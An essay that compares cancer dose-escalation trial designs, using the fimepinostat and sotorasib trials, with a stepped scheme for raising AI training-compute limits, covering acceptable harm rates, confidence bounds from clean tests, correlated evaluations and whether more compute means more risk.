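# Dose-Escalation Trial Designs as Models for Stepped Increases in AI Training Compute

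## How drug trials raise a dose, and what raising training compute in steps would mean

A Phase I trial is the first trial of a new drug in people, or in a new group of people such as children. Its main purpose is to find a dose that patients can tolerate. Doctors start with a low dose and raise it in steps, following rules they wrote before the first patient enrolled.

AI developers also raise training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, in steps. Suppose a company has halted its own large training runs, or a government has halted everyone's, and the parties want to resume. Someone has to decide how large the next run may be, what to check when it ends, and which results would rule out a larger one. Cancer researchers have worked on roughly similar decisions for decades. How much of their method carries over depends on its details, which are easiest to see in a real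 trial.

### One trial, from first cohort to recommended dose

Fimepinostat is an oral cancer drug that adults had taken in earlier trials. *A Phase 1 Trial of Fimepinostat in Children and Adolescents* (Shulman, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reported the first data on its side effects in children. The patients were between 1 and 21 years old, had cancers that had returned or resisted treatment, and had received a median of five earlier lines of therapy. Phase I cancer trials typically enrol patients like these, who have advanced disease and have run out of standard options, as *Integrating artificial intelligence in drug discovery and early drug development* notes.

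The investigators planned four rising dose levels: 18.75, 27.5, 35 and 45 milligrams per square metre of body surface. They started at the second level, which was 78 percent of the equivalent adult dose, so they had one lower level to fall back on. Each step up from there was under 30 percent.

They also defined in advance which side effects would be severe enough to count against raising the dose. Such a side effect is called a dose-limiting toxicity, or DLT. Braun (2014) points out in *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials* that it need not be life-threatening or irreversible. In the fimepinostat trial, DLTs included any Grade 4 drop in platelets, red cells or neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), on a standard scale where Grade 5 is death. They also included most other side effects of Grade 3 or above that the doctors attributed to the drug, though not, for example,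 severe nausea that eased within 72 hours. Only side effects in the first 28 days counted. A patient who had no DLT but took less than three-quarters of the planned dose in that time gave no usable result. Twelve of the fifteen patients enrolled in the escalation gave usable results.

The trial followed the 3+3 design, a fixed rule for deciding after every three patients whether to escalate, repeat or stop, based on the number of DLTs. A cohort is the small group that receives one dose level before the next decision. The first cohort, at 27.5, had no DLTs in three patients, and there were also none in three at 35. At 45 there was one DLT in six patients, and since 45 was the highest planned level, it became the recommended dose for further testing.

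Then the investigators opened the trial to more patients at 45, and the first three all had DLTs. That set off a safety rule they had fixed beforehand, and they cut the recommended dose to 35. If the true chance of a DLT at 45 had been the one in six that the escalation suggested, three in a row would happen about once in 216 tries. So either the earlier six had been lucky, or the new patients, whom the investigators had picked for tumours with a particular genetic driver, were more vulnerable. With numbers this small nobody can tell. Even at 35 the final count was one DLT in five usable results, which is 20 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval running from 0.5 to 72. (The drug did not work, either: of 23 patients whose tumours the doctors could assess, none had a partial or complete response.)

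Such a trial looks for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose at which the probability of a DLT does not exceed the rate the trial accepts, called the target rate. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts the target rate usually at around 20 to 33 percent. Even a successful trial therefore recommends a dose at which between one patient in five and one in three will have a serious side effect.

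Clinical papers define the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) differently. In North America it is the recommended dose, while elsewhere it is the dose level above that, according to *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*. Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era* describes how a dose at or just below the limit becomes the default for the trials that follow. Under either definition, a mistake in Phase I can therefore carry over into later trials.

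### Why the rule comes first

Treating every patient at the lowest dose would be cautious, but that dose probably does nothing for them. North, Kocher and Sasieni (2019), in *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, describe the central problem as escalating quickly, so that few patients receive doses too weak to help, while limiting how often patients are harmed.

Braun adds a second tension, between finding the right dose for future patients and treating the trial's own patients at that dose. Ideally everyone would get the MTD from the start. But if the investigators guessed the MTD, gave everyone that dose, and were wrong, they would have learned nothing about the alternatives. Some patients therefore receive a dose that is probably not the best one, so that the investigators can learn from it.

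Teams do better to settle these trade-offs before the results come in. If one of three patients has a bad reaction, a team that wants to continue can nearly always find something unusual about that patient, and sometimes that will be the real explanation. Braun gives the example of a new drug for patients who are also receiving a bone marrow transplant, which can itself make platelets collapse. If the protocol lists platelet collapse as a DLT, no one will know whether the dose or the transplant caused it.

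Dose-escalation rules differ in how much of the trial data they use. The 3+3 design uses only the number of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at the current level. The continual reassessment method (CRM) re-estimates the whole dose-toxicity curve after each result and picks the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target. In some trials, a separate body must also approve each increase. *Intrathecal nivolumab in metastatic solid tumors with leptomeningeal disease* reports a trial with levels of 20, 30, 40 and 50 milligrams, in which a data and safety monitoring board reviewed all the safety data after each cohort and approved each increase. The first three participants at 50 milligrams had no DLTs, but the board still asked for three more participants.

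### What a stepped return to larger training runs would look like

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of about 2×10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2×10²⁵ for its GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, whereas the highest dose of fimepinostat was 1.6 times the starting dose.

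In a stepped scheme, the parties might first permit training runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP (the numbers here are illustrative). A developer trains a model at that scale, and evaluators test it for dangerous abilities and for signs that its developer cannot control it. The next stage is a compute gate, a decision point at which permission for a larger training run depends on evidence from the current scale. If the evidence is good enough, the limit rises to 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the cycle repeats. If the evaluators have seen a stopping event, an observation defined in advance as blocking the next step, the limit stays where it is or comes down.

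Belfield grants that tying scrutiny to specific capabilities would be more direct than rationing compute, since the worry is about what models can do. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, while they can know the size of a run beforehand. A drug dose is similarly useful because the doctor can measure it before seeing how the patient reacts.

A unit of training compute is less stable than a milligram, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Researchers therefore also speak of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal values stand for roughly equal capability. In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) put the pace of improvement at a halving of compute needs every nine months. That figure is rough and three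 years old, but it shows the size of the problem. If a halt stopped large runs for eighteen months while research on algorithms continued at that pace, the compute needed for a given result would fall to a quarter. A developer who then repeated a run of the old size, believing it to be the familiar dose, would be giving about four times the old dose in effective compute.

### Who has proposed anything like it

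No one appears to have published a worked dose-escalation design for training compute. There are proposals to approve frontier models roughly as governments approve drugs or aircraft, and others to scale up in stages with tests along the way.

*Certified Safe* (2024) has the most detailed scheme for approving training runs before they start. It takes aircraft certification as its main model and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as another example. A developer planning a run above some large compute threshold would first need a training authorisation from a regulator. The application would include a timeline, an estimate of how the model's capabilities will progress, and security measures that the regulator can verify. Experiments after training would then determine whether the developer may deploy the model. Belfield sketches a more gradual approach in which companies first notify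 the government of large runs, later submit risk assessments, and in time may need approval before they start. His threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which he expects to rise over time. Both schemes include a check before training, but neither has a rule for using the results at one scale to set the size of the next run. A rule of this kind, applied to doses, is central to a Phase I design.

Hillebrandt's proposal for scaling in stages comes closer to dose escalation. He proposes that a developer with a new algorithm or dataset first train with far less compute than the frontier model used, pause at perhaps 10¹⁹ FLOP, and test. If the small model already beats the previous frontier model, he expects a jump in capability and would stop training. Past 10²² FLOP, the tests should come at ever shorter intervals, and no run should exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. He also suggests a statistical test, with a significance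 level fixed beforehand, to tell a real jump from noise. But his short proposal doesn't include an acceptable rate of harm or a procedure for restarting after a stop.

The comparison with drug regulation has met resistance in Washington this year. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly cited the FDA as a model for reviewing AI systems, and within about three weeks President Trump had postponed the draft order on such reviews. The draft was voluntary anyway and expressly ruled out being read as authority for mandatory licensing, according to Görgen (2026) in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. In early June Trump did sign an order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The cognitive scientist Gary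 Marcus, who had asked the Senate for FDA-like checks three years earlier, was delighted, as he wrote in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*. But the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A month later Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

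Even if that order were binding, it would correspond to the wrong stage of drug regulation. A review before release resembles the decision to let a company sell a drug, which comes years after Phase I. A compute gate has to apply before the larger model exists, because a developer can use a model internally, or thieves can steal it, even if it is never released.

Clinical statisticians have mostly encountered AI as a tool. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) tests how well five language models recommend designs for 617 early cancer trials, which is the reverse of using those designs to govern language models. The label "phase 1" doesn't reliably identify relevant work either, because medical AI trials sometimes carry it without any dose finding, as the physician Vinay Prasad complained about one in the *Lancet*. The comparison therefore has to draw on both clinical trial design and compute governance,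 two literatures whose authors have rarely had reason to read each other's work.

### Matching the parts

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (mxschons, 2024), by a physician with experience of clinical trials, comes closest to a ready-made mapping between drug development and AI development. It contrasts how much the two industries spend on safety and how many independent parties each involves. A longer table pairs the steps of drug development with those of AI development. The early laboratory stages match well, but the AI column lists no controlled real-world testing beside the clinical phases, which include Phase I. The table below covers only the parts that an escalation scheme needs.

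| Phase I trial | Stepped compute scheme | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute, or preferably effective compute | Fairly well. Planners can set both in advance, but better algorithms change what a FLOP buys. |
| Dose level | The permitted scale at each step | Well. |
| Patient | The model, the training run or the public | **No clean counterpart.** |
| Cohort | The training runs at one scale before the next decision | **No clean counterpart.** There may be only one run, and similar runs are not independent. |
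| Toxicity (DLT) | Stopping event | Partly. A DLT is a harm that has already happened to one person; a stopping event may have to be a warning sign. |
| Sponsor | The AI developer | Well. Each pays for the work and gains if it succeeds. |
| Regulator and safety board | A licensing body and independent evaluators | **No settled counterpart.** mxschons entered "unclear" for the agency and "not a standard" for the safety committee. |

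Toxicity in a drug trial means harm to the person who takes the drug. As mxschons observes, trials are not built to find out whether someone could use the drug as a weapon against others. Much of the worry about AI is about that kind of misuse. A compute scheme would need stopping events for it, which Phase I trials have no tradition of defining.

The patient row is the hardest to fill in. The model is one candidate because evaluators examine it, but nobody runs the scheme to protect the model from harm, and there is no model to examine before the "dose" of training compute.

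The training run could also stand in for the patient, since it receives the compute and can be counted. But Belfield notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so a cohort of three could take a year or more to fill. Testing one model a thousand times does not solve this, just as Shulman and colleagues could not have learned how the next child would react by running a thousand blood tests on one child. It is also unclear whether a developer who pauses a run, tests the model and trains it further has moved to a new patient or raised the dose in the same one. Hillebrandt's proposal depends on raising the dose in the same patient, which the fimepinostat trial did not allow.

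The public would bear the harm if an increase in training compute went badly wrong. mxschons finds little or no history of drug development harming people who never took the drug, but notes a strong suspicion that AI could seriously harm bystanders. Unlike patients in a Phase I trial, who usually have few other options and may benefit from the drug, the public has not consented to the risk.

A target toxicity rate of 25 or 30 percent is defensible in a drug trial only because the person who takes the dose and shows the reaction also bears the harm, and has consented to the trial. When training compute is raised in steps, the dose is the compute used in a training run and the reaction appears in the resulting model, but the harm falls on people who may never have heard of the run or the model.

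## Setting the acceptable rate of harm and the evidence needed to show it

Cancer trials often set their target rate for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at 25 to 33 percent. Hardly anyone would accept an ordinary medicine that made a third of its users seriously ill, so someone designing a compute scheme needs to know why this rate is accepted in cancer trials and which of those reasons would also apply to AI.

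### Why cancer trials accept so much harm

Much of the explanation lies in how older cancer drugs work. They kill dividing cells, healthy ones included, and doctors reasoned that a dose too weak to hurt the patient would also be too weak to hurt the tumour. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* gives a strong form of this argument, that without some toxicity there will be no efficacy, so researchers commonly treat toxicity as a stand-in for efficacy. On that view, a target toxicity rate of 5 percent would give most patients a dose that did nothing for a disease likely to kill them.

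The patients are also very ill, with few or no standard treatments left. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) reviewed patient records from 465 phase 1 trials for solid tumours that the institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Of the 13,847 patients, 8.0 percent died during treatment from any cause, but only 0.7 percent died from causes that doctors considered at least possibly related to the treatment (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 0.8). That 0.7 percent rate did not change over the two decades.

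Patients also agree to the risk. Naoko Takebe, an NCI researcher, told Reynolds in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials* that oncologists have to offer the option and patients ultimately decide. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* notes that many writers have objected that these patients are vulnerable and have unrealistic hopes of benefit. The NCI figures partly support both views. The share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially or disappeared rose from 9.6 percent in 2000–05 to 18.0 percent in 2013–19, but over the whole period it was 15.8 percent for drug combinations and only 3.5 percent for single drugs. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, which covered 3,569 patients, found a rate of about 3 percent among children with solid tumours. A patient who takes an untried drug on its own therefore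 accepts a real risk for a small chance of benefit.

Finally, patients usually recover from the harm. *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity* places severe DLTs "beyond readily reversible events", but only in the sense that a planned change of dose would not be enough to deal with them. The most common severe side effects in the NCI trials were low blood counts, most often a shortage of neutrophils, which affected 16.9 percent of patients. Doctors can usually treat these or wait for the counts to recover.

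Cancer trials work with a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rate of around 30 percent and a treatment-related death rate below 1 percent, but only the DLT rate appears in the protocol as a target. A designer who took 30 percent from oncology as the acceptable rate of catastrophe would be using a figure for harm that patients mostly recover from. The death rate is closer to what the designer needs, but researchers observed it afterwards rather than setting it as a goal. It may also understate the risk of early trials in general. Takebe notes that the NCI sponsors few first-in-human trials and mostly tests new combinations, often of drugs whose separate effects are already known.

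### Healthy volunteers, and people who never volunteered

For most drugs outside cancer, the first people to take them are healthy, so the volunteers gain only payment and the medical benefit goes to future patients. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* starkly describes the purpose of these trials as inducing harm in healthy people to learn what the drug does. Investigators keep that harm small, and none would accept a target of one severe reaction in three volunteers. They start at doses they expect to be nearly inert, and most of the harms are mild and brief. Serious adverse events are rare, but severe toxicity has occurred, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

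The people exposed to a failed compute step are more like healthy volunteers than cancer patients, because most of them don't have a fatal illness that only a larger model could cure. Some have illnesses that a better model might help cure, which is an argument for going faster, but that argument doesn't apply to everyone else who bears the risk. Unlike volunteers, the people exposed can't withdraw. A government could consent on their behalf, as it does for dams and power stations, but that does little for people in other countries.

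The public would also be exposed at every step of a compute increase, like a volunteer who enrols in one trial after another. Nobody knows the cumulative risk to such volunteers, because ethics boards assess each study separately. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of serious public harm, ten steps carry a chance of about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99^10). A target that seems strict for one step can therefore allow too much risk overall, so the parties should set the total first and divide it among the steps. One proposal for AI sets a monthly cap instead.

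The parties can accept stopping events far more often than the harm itself if those events are warning signs that evaluators see in a secure test. Suppose the parties will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm at each step, and believe that one stopping event in 50 would otherwise have led to such harm. They could then tolerate a stopping event at one step in 20. But this calculation assumes that serious harm never occurs without a warning, and nobody has the data to estimate the one in 50. In oncology, the corresponding ratio of deaths to severe but survivable reactions comes from data on thousands of patients.

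### When the highest tolerable dose is the wrong goal

The case for a high target rate depends on benefit rising with dose. Many newer cancer drugs act on a particular molecule in the tumour, and once the drug has blocked nearly all of it, a larger dose adds side effects but little benefit. Friends of Cancer Research's *Optimizing Dosing in Oncology Drug Development* (2021) notes that the drug often reaches this saturation point below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Many doctors and patients still assume that a higher dose works better, and companies worry that comparing doses will delay them.

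The FDA set up Project Optimus to move companies away from habitually choosing the maximum tolerated dose and, according to its clinical lead, to reform how they choose doses for cancer drugs (Shah, in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*). The FDA's final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (August 2024), traces the habit to chemotherapy, where a little more drug often had a much larger effect and patients had few alternatives. Patients may take the newer drugs for months or years, and over that time even mild diarrhoea can make someone give up a treatment that works. Trials that count only severe reactions in the first few weeks can miss these effects.

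The FDA now recommends that companies compare several doses before they apply for approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The comparison should be large enough to assess the activity and safety of each dose, but it need not be large enough to prove one dose superior. The agency also asks companies to write down in advance what they will do if toxicity is too high, such as pausing the trial or dropping one of the doses. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can put a trial on hold if a company hasn't justified its dose.

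One reason to compare doses early is that a dose is hard to change once the drug is on sale. The best-known case is Amgen's sotorasib (Lumakras), which blocks KRAS G12C, a mutated protein that drives some lung cancers. In May 2021 the FDA approved it at 960 milligrams, or eight pills, a day under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it gathers more. But patients absorbed little more of the drug from 960 milligrams than from 180, according to *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, and for the first time the FDA required a company to re-examine a dose after approval.

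In *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients*, Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues randomly assigned 209 patients to one of the two doses. Four times the dose produced only about 1.3 times the exposure in the blood.

| Outcome | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time before the cancer worsened or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
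| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects | 35.6% | 19.3% |
| Patients who stopped treatment early | 12.5% | 9.6% |

(The last two rows come from *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*.) With about 105 patients in each group, the gap in response could easily be due to chance. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 4 percentage points in favour of the lower dose to 20 in favour of the higher one. The investigators did not design the trial to formally test the difference.

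Amgen and its critics each drew stronger conclusions from these numbers than the trial could support. Amgen concluded in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that 960 milligrams had the better balance of benefit and risk, citing its other trials as well. Senator Richard Durbin wrote to Amgen's chief executive that the lower dose had shown similar efficacy with much less toxicity. He also pointed out that the lower dose would use a quarter of the pills and so bring in a quarter of the revenue, on a drug with a list price of $17,900 a month (Durbin, 2024). According to Amgen (2023), the FDA judged that the company had met the requirement to compare doses, and the dose stayed at 960 milligrams. In the same review, the agency declined to grant full approval, on the basis of a different trial, and asked for another study by February 2028.

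The case for the higher dose has since strengthened. In January 2025 the FDA approved sotorasib for colorectal cancer in combination with another Amgen drug, panitumumab (BioSpace, *Looking Beyond Obesity, Amgen Wins Colorectal Cancer Expansion for Lumakras*, 2025). The trial behind that approval again included a 240-milligram group. Deaths numbered 24 at the higher dose, 28 at the lower and 30 among patients on standard treatments (CancerNetwork, *Sotorasib at 960 mg Plus Panitumumab Emerges as SOC*), but the survival differences were not statistically significant. Last month Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain (2026) revisited Project Optimus in *Old Habits Die Hard*, after the announcement that divarasib, a newer drug against the same mutation, had improved survival compared with sotorasib's generation of drugs. If doctors switch to divarasib, the question of sotorasib's dose may become irrelevant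 before it is answered.

### Should a compute scheme look for the highest tolerable scale?

A stepped compute scheme could easily end up with the older goal of dose-escalation trials, which is to find the highest tolerable dose. If the rule is to raise the limit until evaluators see a stopping event, the parties are looking for the largest training run they can tolerate. They could instead look for the smallest run that delivers the benefits they want, and stop there even if it passes every safety check.

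The case for the smaller goal doesn't require AI capability to level off, because the public benefit from a particular use can flatten while capability keeps rising. Sotorasib's benefit seems to flatten because patients absorb hardly any more of the drug at higher doses, and training compute may have no such ceiling. But a model that already transcribes speech almost perfectly has little left to gain at that task from a run three times larger. The larger run would mainly improve other abilities, perhaps including ones that the parties are worried about.

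A developer's private benefit may not level off as its training runs grow. A company gains from having a better model than its competitor even when the difference matters little to users, and it will argue for the next step on that basis. Amgen likewise earned more from a dose of eight pills than from a dose of two, whatever the right dose was. So a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a larger run is worthwhile.

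A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compare a scale with the one above it without training the larger model, which is what the gate is meant to control. Doctors who compare two doses also expose some patients to the higher one, but they can limit that exposure to a hundred or so consenting people. Before permitting 3×10²⁶ FLOP, the parties to a compute scheme could instead look at what the step to 10²⁶ had achieved over the previous scale, and for which uses. Friends of Cancer Research recommends that if two doses are similar in efficacy and safety, the company should proceed with the lower one. The equivalent in a compute scheme would be to hold the limit when the last step achieved little.

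The FDA suggests hiding from patients and investigators who is on which dose, since they may expect the higher one to work better. Such a comparison could take the same precaution, because it is fairly easy to have people grade the output of two models without knowing which one used more compute. The result would still be uncertain, since some uses of a model appear only after people have had it for a while. A developer could also reply that nobody can name the valuable abilities yet, which may be true, but the same would apply to the dangerous abilities.

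### What a run of clean results can show

Once the parties have agreed on an acceptable rate of harm, they need to know how much evidence would show that a step meets it. The simplest case is a series of observations in which no harm occurs.

Let p be the true probability of an event in each observation, and let the observations be independent, so that one result does not change the odds of another. The chance of seeing no events in n observations is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean series is unlikely. To find the upper limit, take the value of p at which a clean series would happen only 5 percent of the time:

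(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A series with no observed harm would be even less likely at any higher rate, so the data rule out higher rates at the 95 percent level but not lower ones.

| Clean, independent observations | 95 percent upper limit on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When n observations include no bad results, the limit is close to 3 divided by n for small rates. Keeping the limit at 1 percent requires 299 observations if there are no bad results, but 473 if there is one.

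Seeing no DLTs in three patients is thus compatible with a DLT rate of 63 percent, about twice what the trial is designed to accept, yet the 3+3 design moves up a level on that result. This can be reasonable because 63 percent is the highest rate compatible with the data, and investigators usually have reasons from animal studies and lower doses to expect a lower one. They can also treat most of the patients who do have a DLT. The rule is meant to guide the choice of the next dose, and three patients are enough for that as long as mistakes are small and recoverable.

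The same arithmetic applies to the reassuring death rate in cancer trials. The NCI's trials averaged about 30 patients each. If nobody in a trial of that size dies from the treatment, the upper limit on the death rate is still 9.5 percent, so no single trial could have shown a rate below 1 percent for its own drug. The rate below 1 percent comes from pooling nearly 14,000 patients, and it is an average across one institute's trials.

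*Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 Bayer studies in which 370 healthy men received an active drug. For any harm that none of them suffered, the upper limit on its rate is about 0.8 percent. But because the pooled studies tested different drugs, this figure describes the sort of drugs Bayer chose to test, and someone with a specific reason to worry about the next drug could not have relied on it.

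### Why a thousand tests of one model are not a thousand patients

An AI developer might respond that 2,995 observations are easy to collect. Evaluators can run a model through thousands of test episodes in a day, each with a new task, and count how many go wrong. If none do, the rate seems to be below 0.1 percent, according to the table.

But the episodes all come from the same model. Whatever its training left in it, good or bad, is present in every one of them. Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that resemble each other. The average of n independent observations, each with variance s², has variance s²/n. If every pair of observations has a correlation of r, the variance grows to (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The correlated observations are then worth as much as this number of independent ones:

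n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r measures how alike two episodes of the same model are, compared with episodes of different models trained at the same scale. Every episode counts in full when r is 0, but when r is 1 all episodes of a given model turn out the same way, so a thousand count as one. With 1,000 episodes and a modest r of 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Running more episodes of the same model hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, so even a million episodes would count as about 10.

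Ten clean observations give an upper limit of 26 percent, whereas a thousand independent ones would have given 0.3 percent. This conversion is rough because the correction is meant for averages, not counts of zero. A fuller calculation, which assumes that event rates vary between models according to a beta distribution, puts the limit at about 7 percent. Both limits are at least 20 times higher than the one for a thousand independent observations. Nobody knows the right value of r, because estimating it would require comparing several models trained separately at the same scale, and at the frontier there is usually only one.

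Correlation between a model's test episodes does not matter when the question is how that particular model behaves. If evaluators draw tasks at random from the work the model will actually do, they can treat each episode as a fresh observation of that model, and 2,995 episodes without a failure put its failure rate below 0.1 percent. A doctor who learned everything about one trial patient would still not know how the next patient will react, but a developer can release copies of the same model that the evaluators tested. A large number of test episodes is therefore real evidence for deciding whether to release that model.

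Tests can show that a model's failure rate is below a limit only if the tasks resemble real use and the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. The limit also has to be low enough for the amount of use. A model that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure, but if people run it a million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily. That might be acceptable if the failures are bad answers about recipes, but not if they are help with a weapon.

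A compute gate applies to the next model, but the evaluators' thousands of observations all come from the current one. The larger model will come from a new training run, probably with different data and methods, and it may have new abilities. The current model is a single observation of what happens when someone trains a model at a given scale. If it shows no harm, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the share of such models that are harmful is 95 percent.

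Counting clean runs at the current scale would not bring the upper limit for the next model below 1 percent. A developer could repeat its run, but few would spend that much compute on a second copy of a model they already have. Several companies may have reached the same scale independently, but their models would resemble one another because developers train on similar text and copy one another's methods. Five such models with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones, so even if all five are clean, the upper limit is still 83 percent. All five would also be at the current scale, while the application is for the next one up. The parties would need something else, such as good evidence about how the danger changes with scale.

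## Checking that more compute means more risk

Drug investigators use results at one dose to judge the risk at another. They can do so only because they assume that the chance of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) never falls as the dose rises. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. If p(d) is the probability of a DLT at dose d, then p(d₁) ≤ p(d₂) whenever d₁ < d₂.

Dose-escalation rules assume that higher doses cause more harm. When three patients in a row had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) on 45 milligrams of fimepinostat, the investigators cut the dose to 35 because they expected less harm there, and they had no reason to try 60. The continual reassessment method (CRM) makes the same assumption by fitting a curve in which the risk of a DLT can only rise with the dose. A compute scheme that lowers its limit after a bad result also assumes that smaller training runs are safer. If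 they aren't, lowering the limit might not reduce the danger.

Few people would dispute that a higher dose of a single toxic drug means more risk. There is good evidence that more training compute also means more risk, but there is some evidence against it.

### Dose and exposure

Two patients who swallow the same dose can end up with very different amounts of drug in the blood. Pharmacologists therefore distinguish the dose from the exposure, which they usually measure as the concentration in the blood added up over time. For many drugs:

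exposure = fraction absorbed × dose / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body rids of the drug each hour. Suppose two patients fully absorb 100 milligrams, and one clears 5 litres an hour and the other 15. The first has an exposure of 20 milligram-hours per litre and the second only 6.7, so the second would need three times the dose to match the first. Exposure can also depend on what else the patient takes. Grapefruit juice, for example, blocks an enzyme that breaks down certain drugs, which raises their blood levels at the same dose. Trials therefore take blood samples, which is how investigators found that exposure to sotorasib rose far less than the dose.

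In a compute scheme, the dose is training compute, and the nearest thing to exposure is capability, or what the model can do. Effective compute is an attempt to convert training compute into capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency, which can come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

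Compute is less closely tied to harm than to capability, because a developer can train a more capable model to refuse dangerous requests. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that training compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. They would use a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. Most of the evidence below concerns capability, so it can show at most that more compute makes models more capable, not that it makes them riskier.

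### How closely capability follows compute

The best-established evidence comes from scaling laws. As developers spend more compute on training, a language model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls fairly smoothly. Scores on tests of ability also tend to rise. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to training compute. They estimate that a model scoring 50 percent on the test would score about 59 percent with three times the compute and about 69 percent with ten times.

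The top models' compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, so almost anything else looks minor by comparison. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. A compute gate might raise the limit by a factor of three, and a change in how the developer trains the model can easily matter more than a step of that size.

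*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how compute can predict capability well overall but poorly in single cases. It separates base models, which have only learned to predict text, from models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or reason. Larger base models quite often scored below smaller ones, but the best scores achieved after further training rose with compute much more consistently. Compute therefore predicts a model's potential better than its performance right after its first training run. A gate should be designed around that potential, since someone may find a way to bring it out later.

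### When the smaller run gives the stronger model

GPT-5 is the best-known counterexample. OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). A gate set just above GPT-4.5 to catch the next generation would have missed GPT-5.

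OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In newer post-training methods, the model practises reasoning through problems, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut the first stage of training by about a factor of ten and get the same performance, but it offers the figure only as a rough guide.

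The capability gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was large. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests to put 179 models on a single capability scale. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, scored 2.65. They also used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. At that rate, matching GPT-5 with GPT-4.5's recipe would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. The estimate ranges from about 16 times to about 100, depending on which Llama family is used.

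Part of the gap may come from inference compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on one index with its reasoning mode on and 41 with it off. The training compute was the same in both cases. Prompts and the software tools around a model also change its scores, much as grapefruit juice changes how much of a fixed dose of some drugs reaches the bloodstream.

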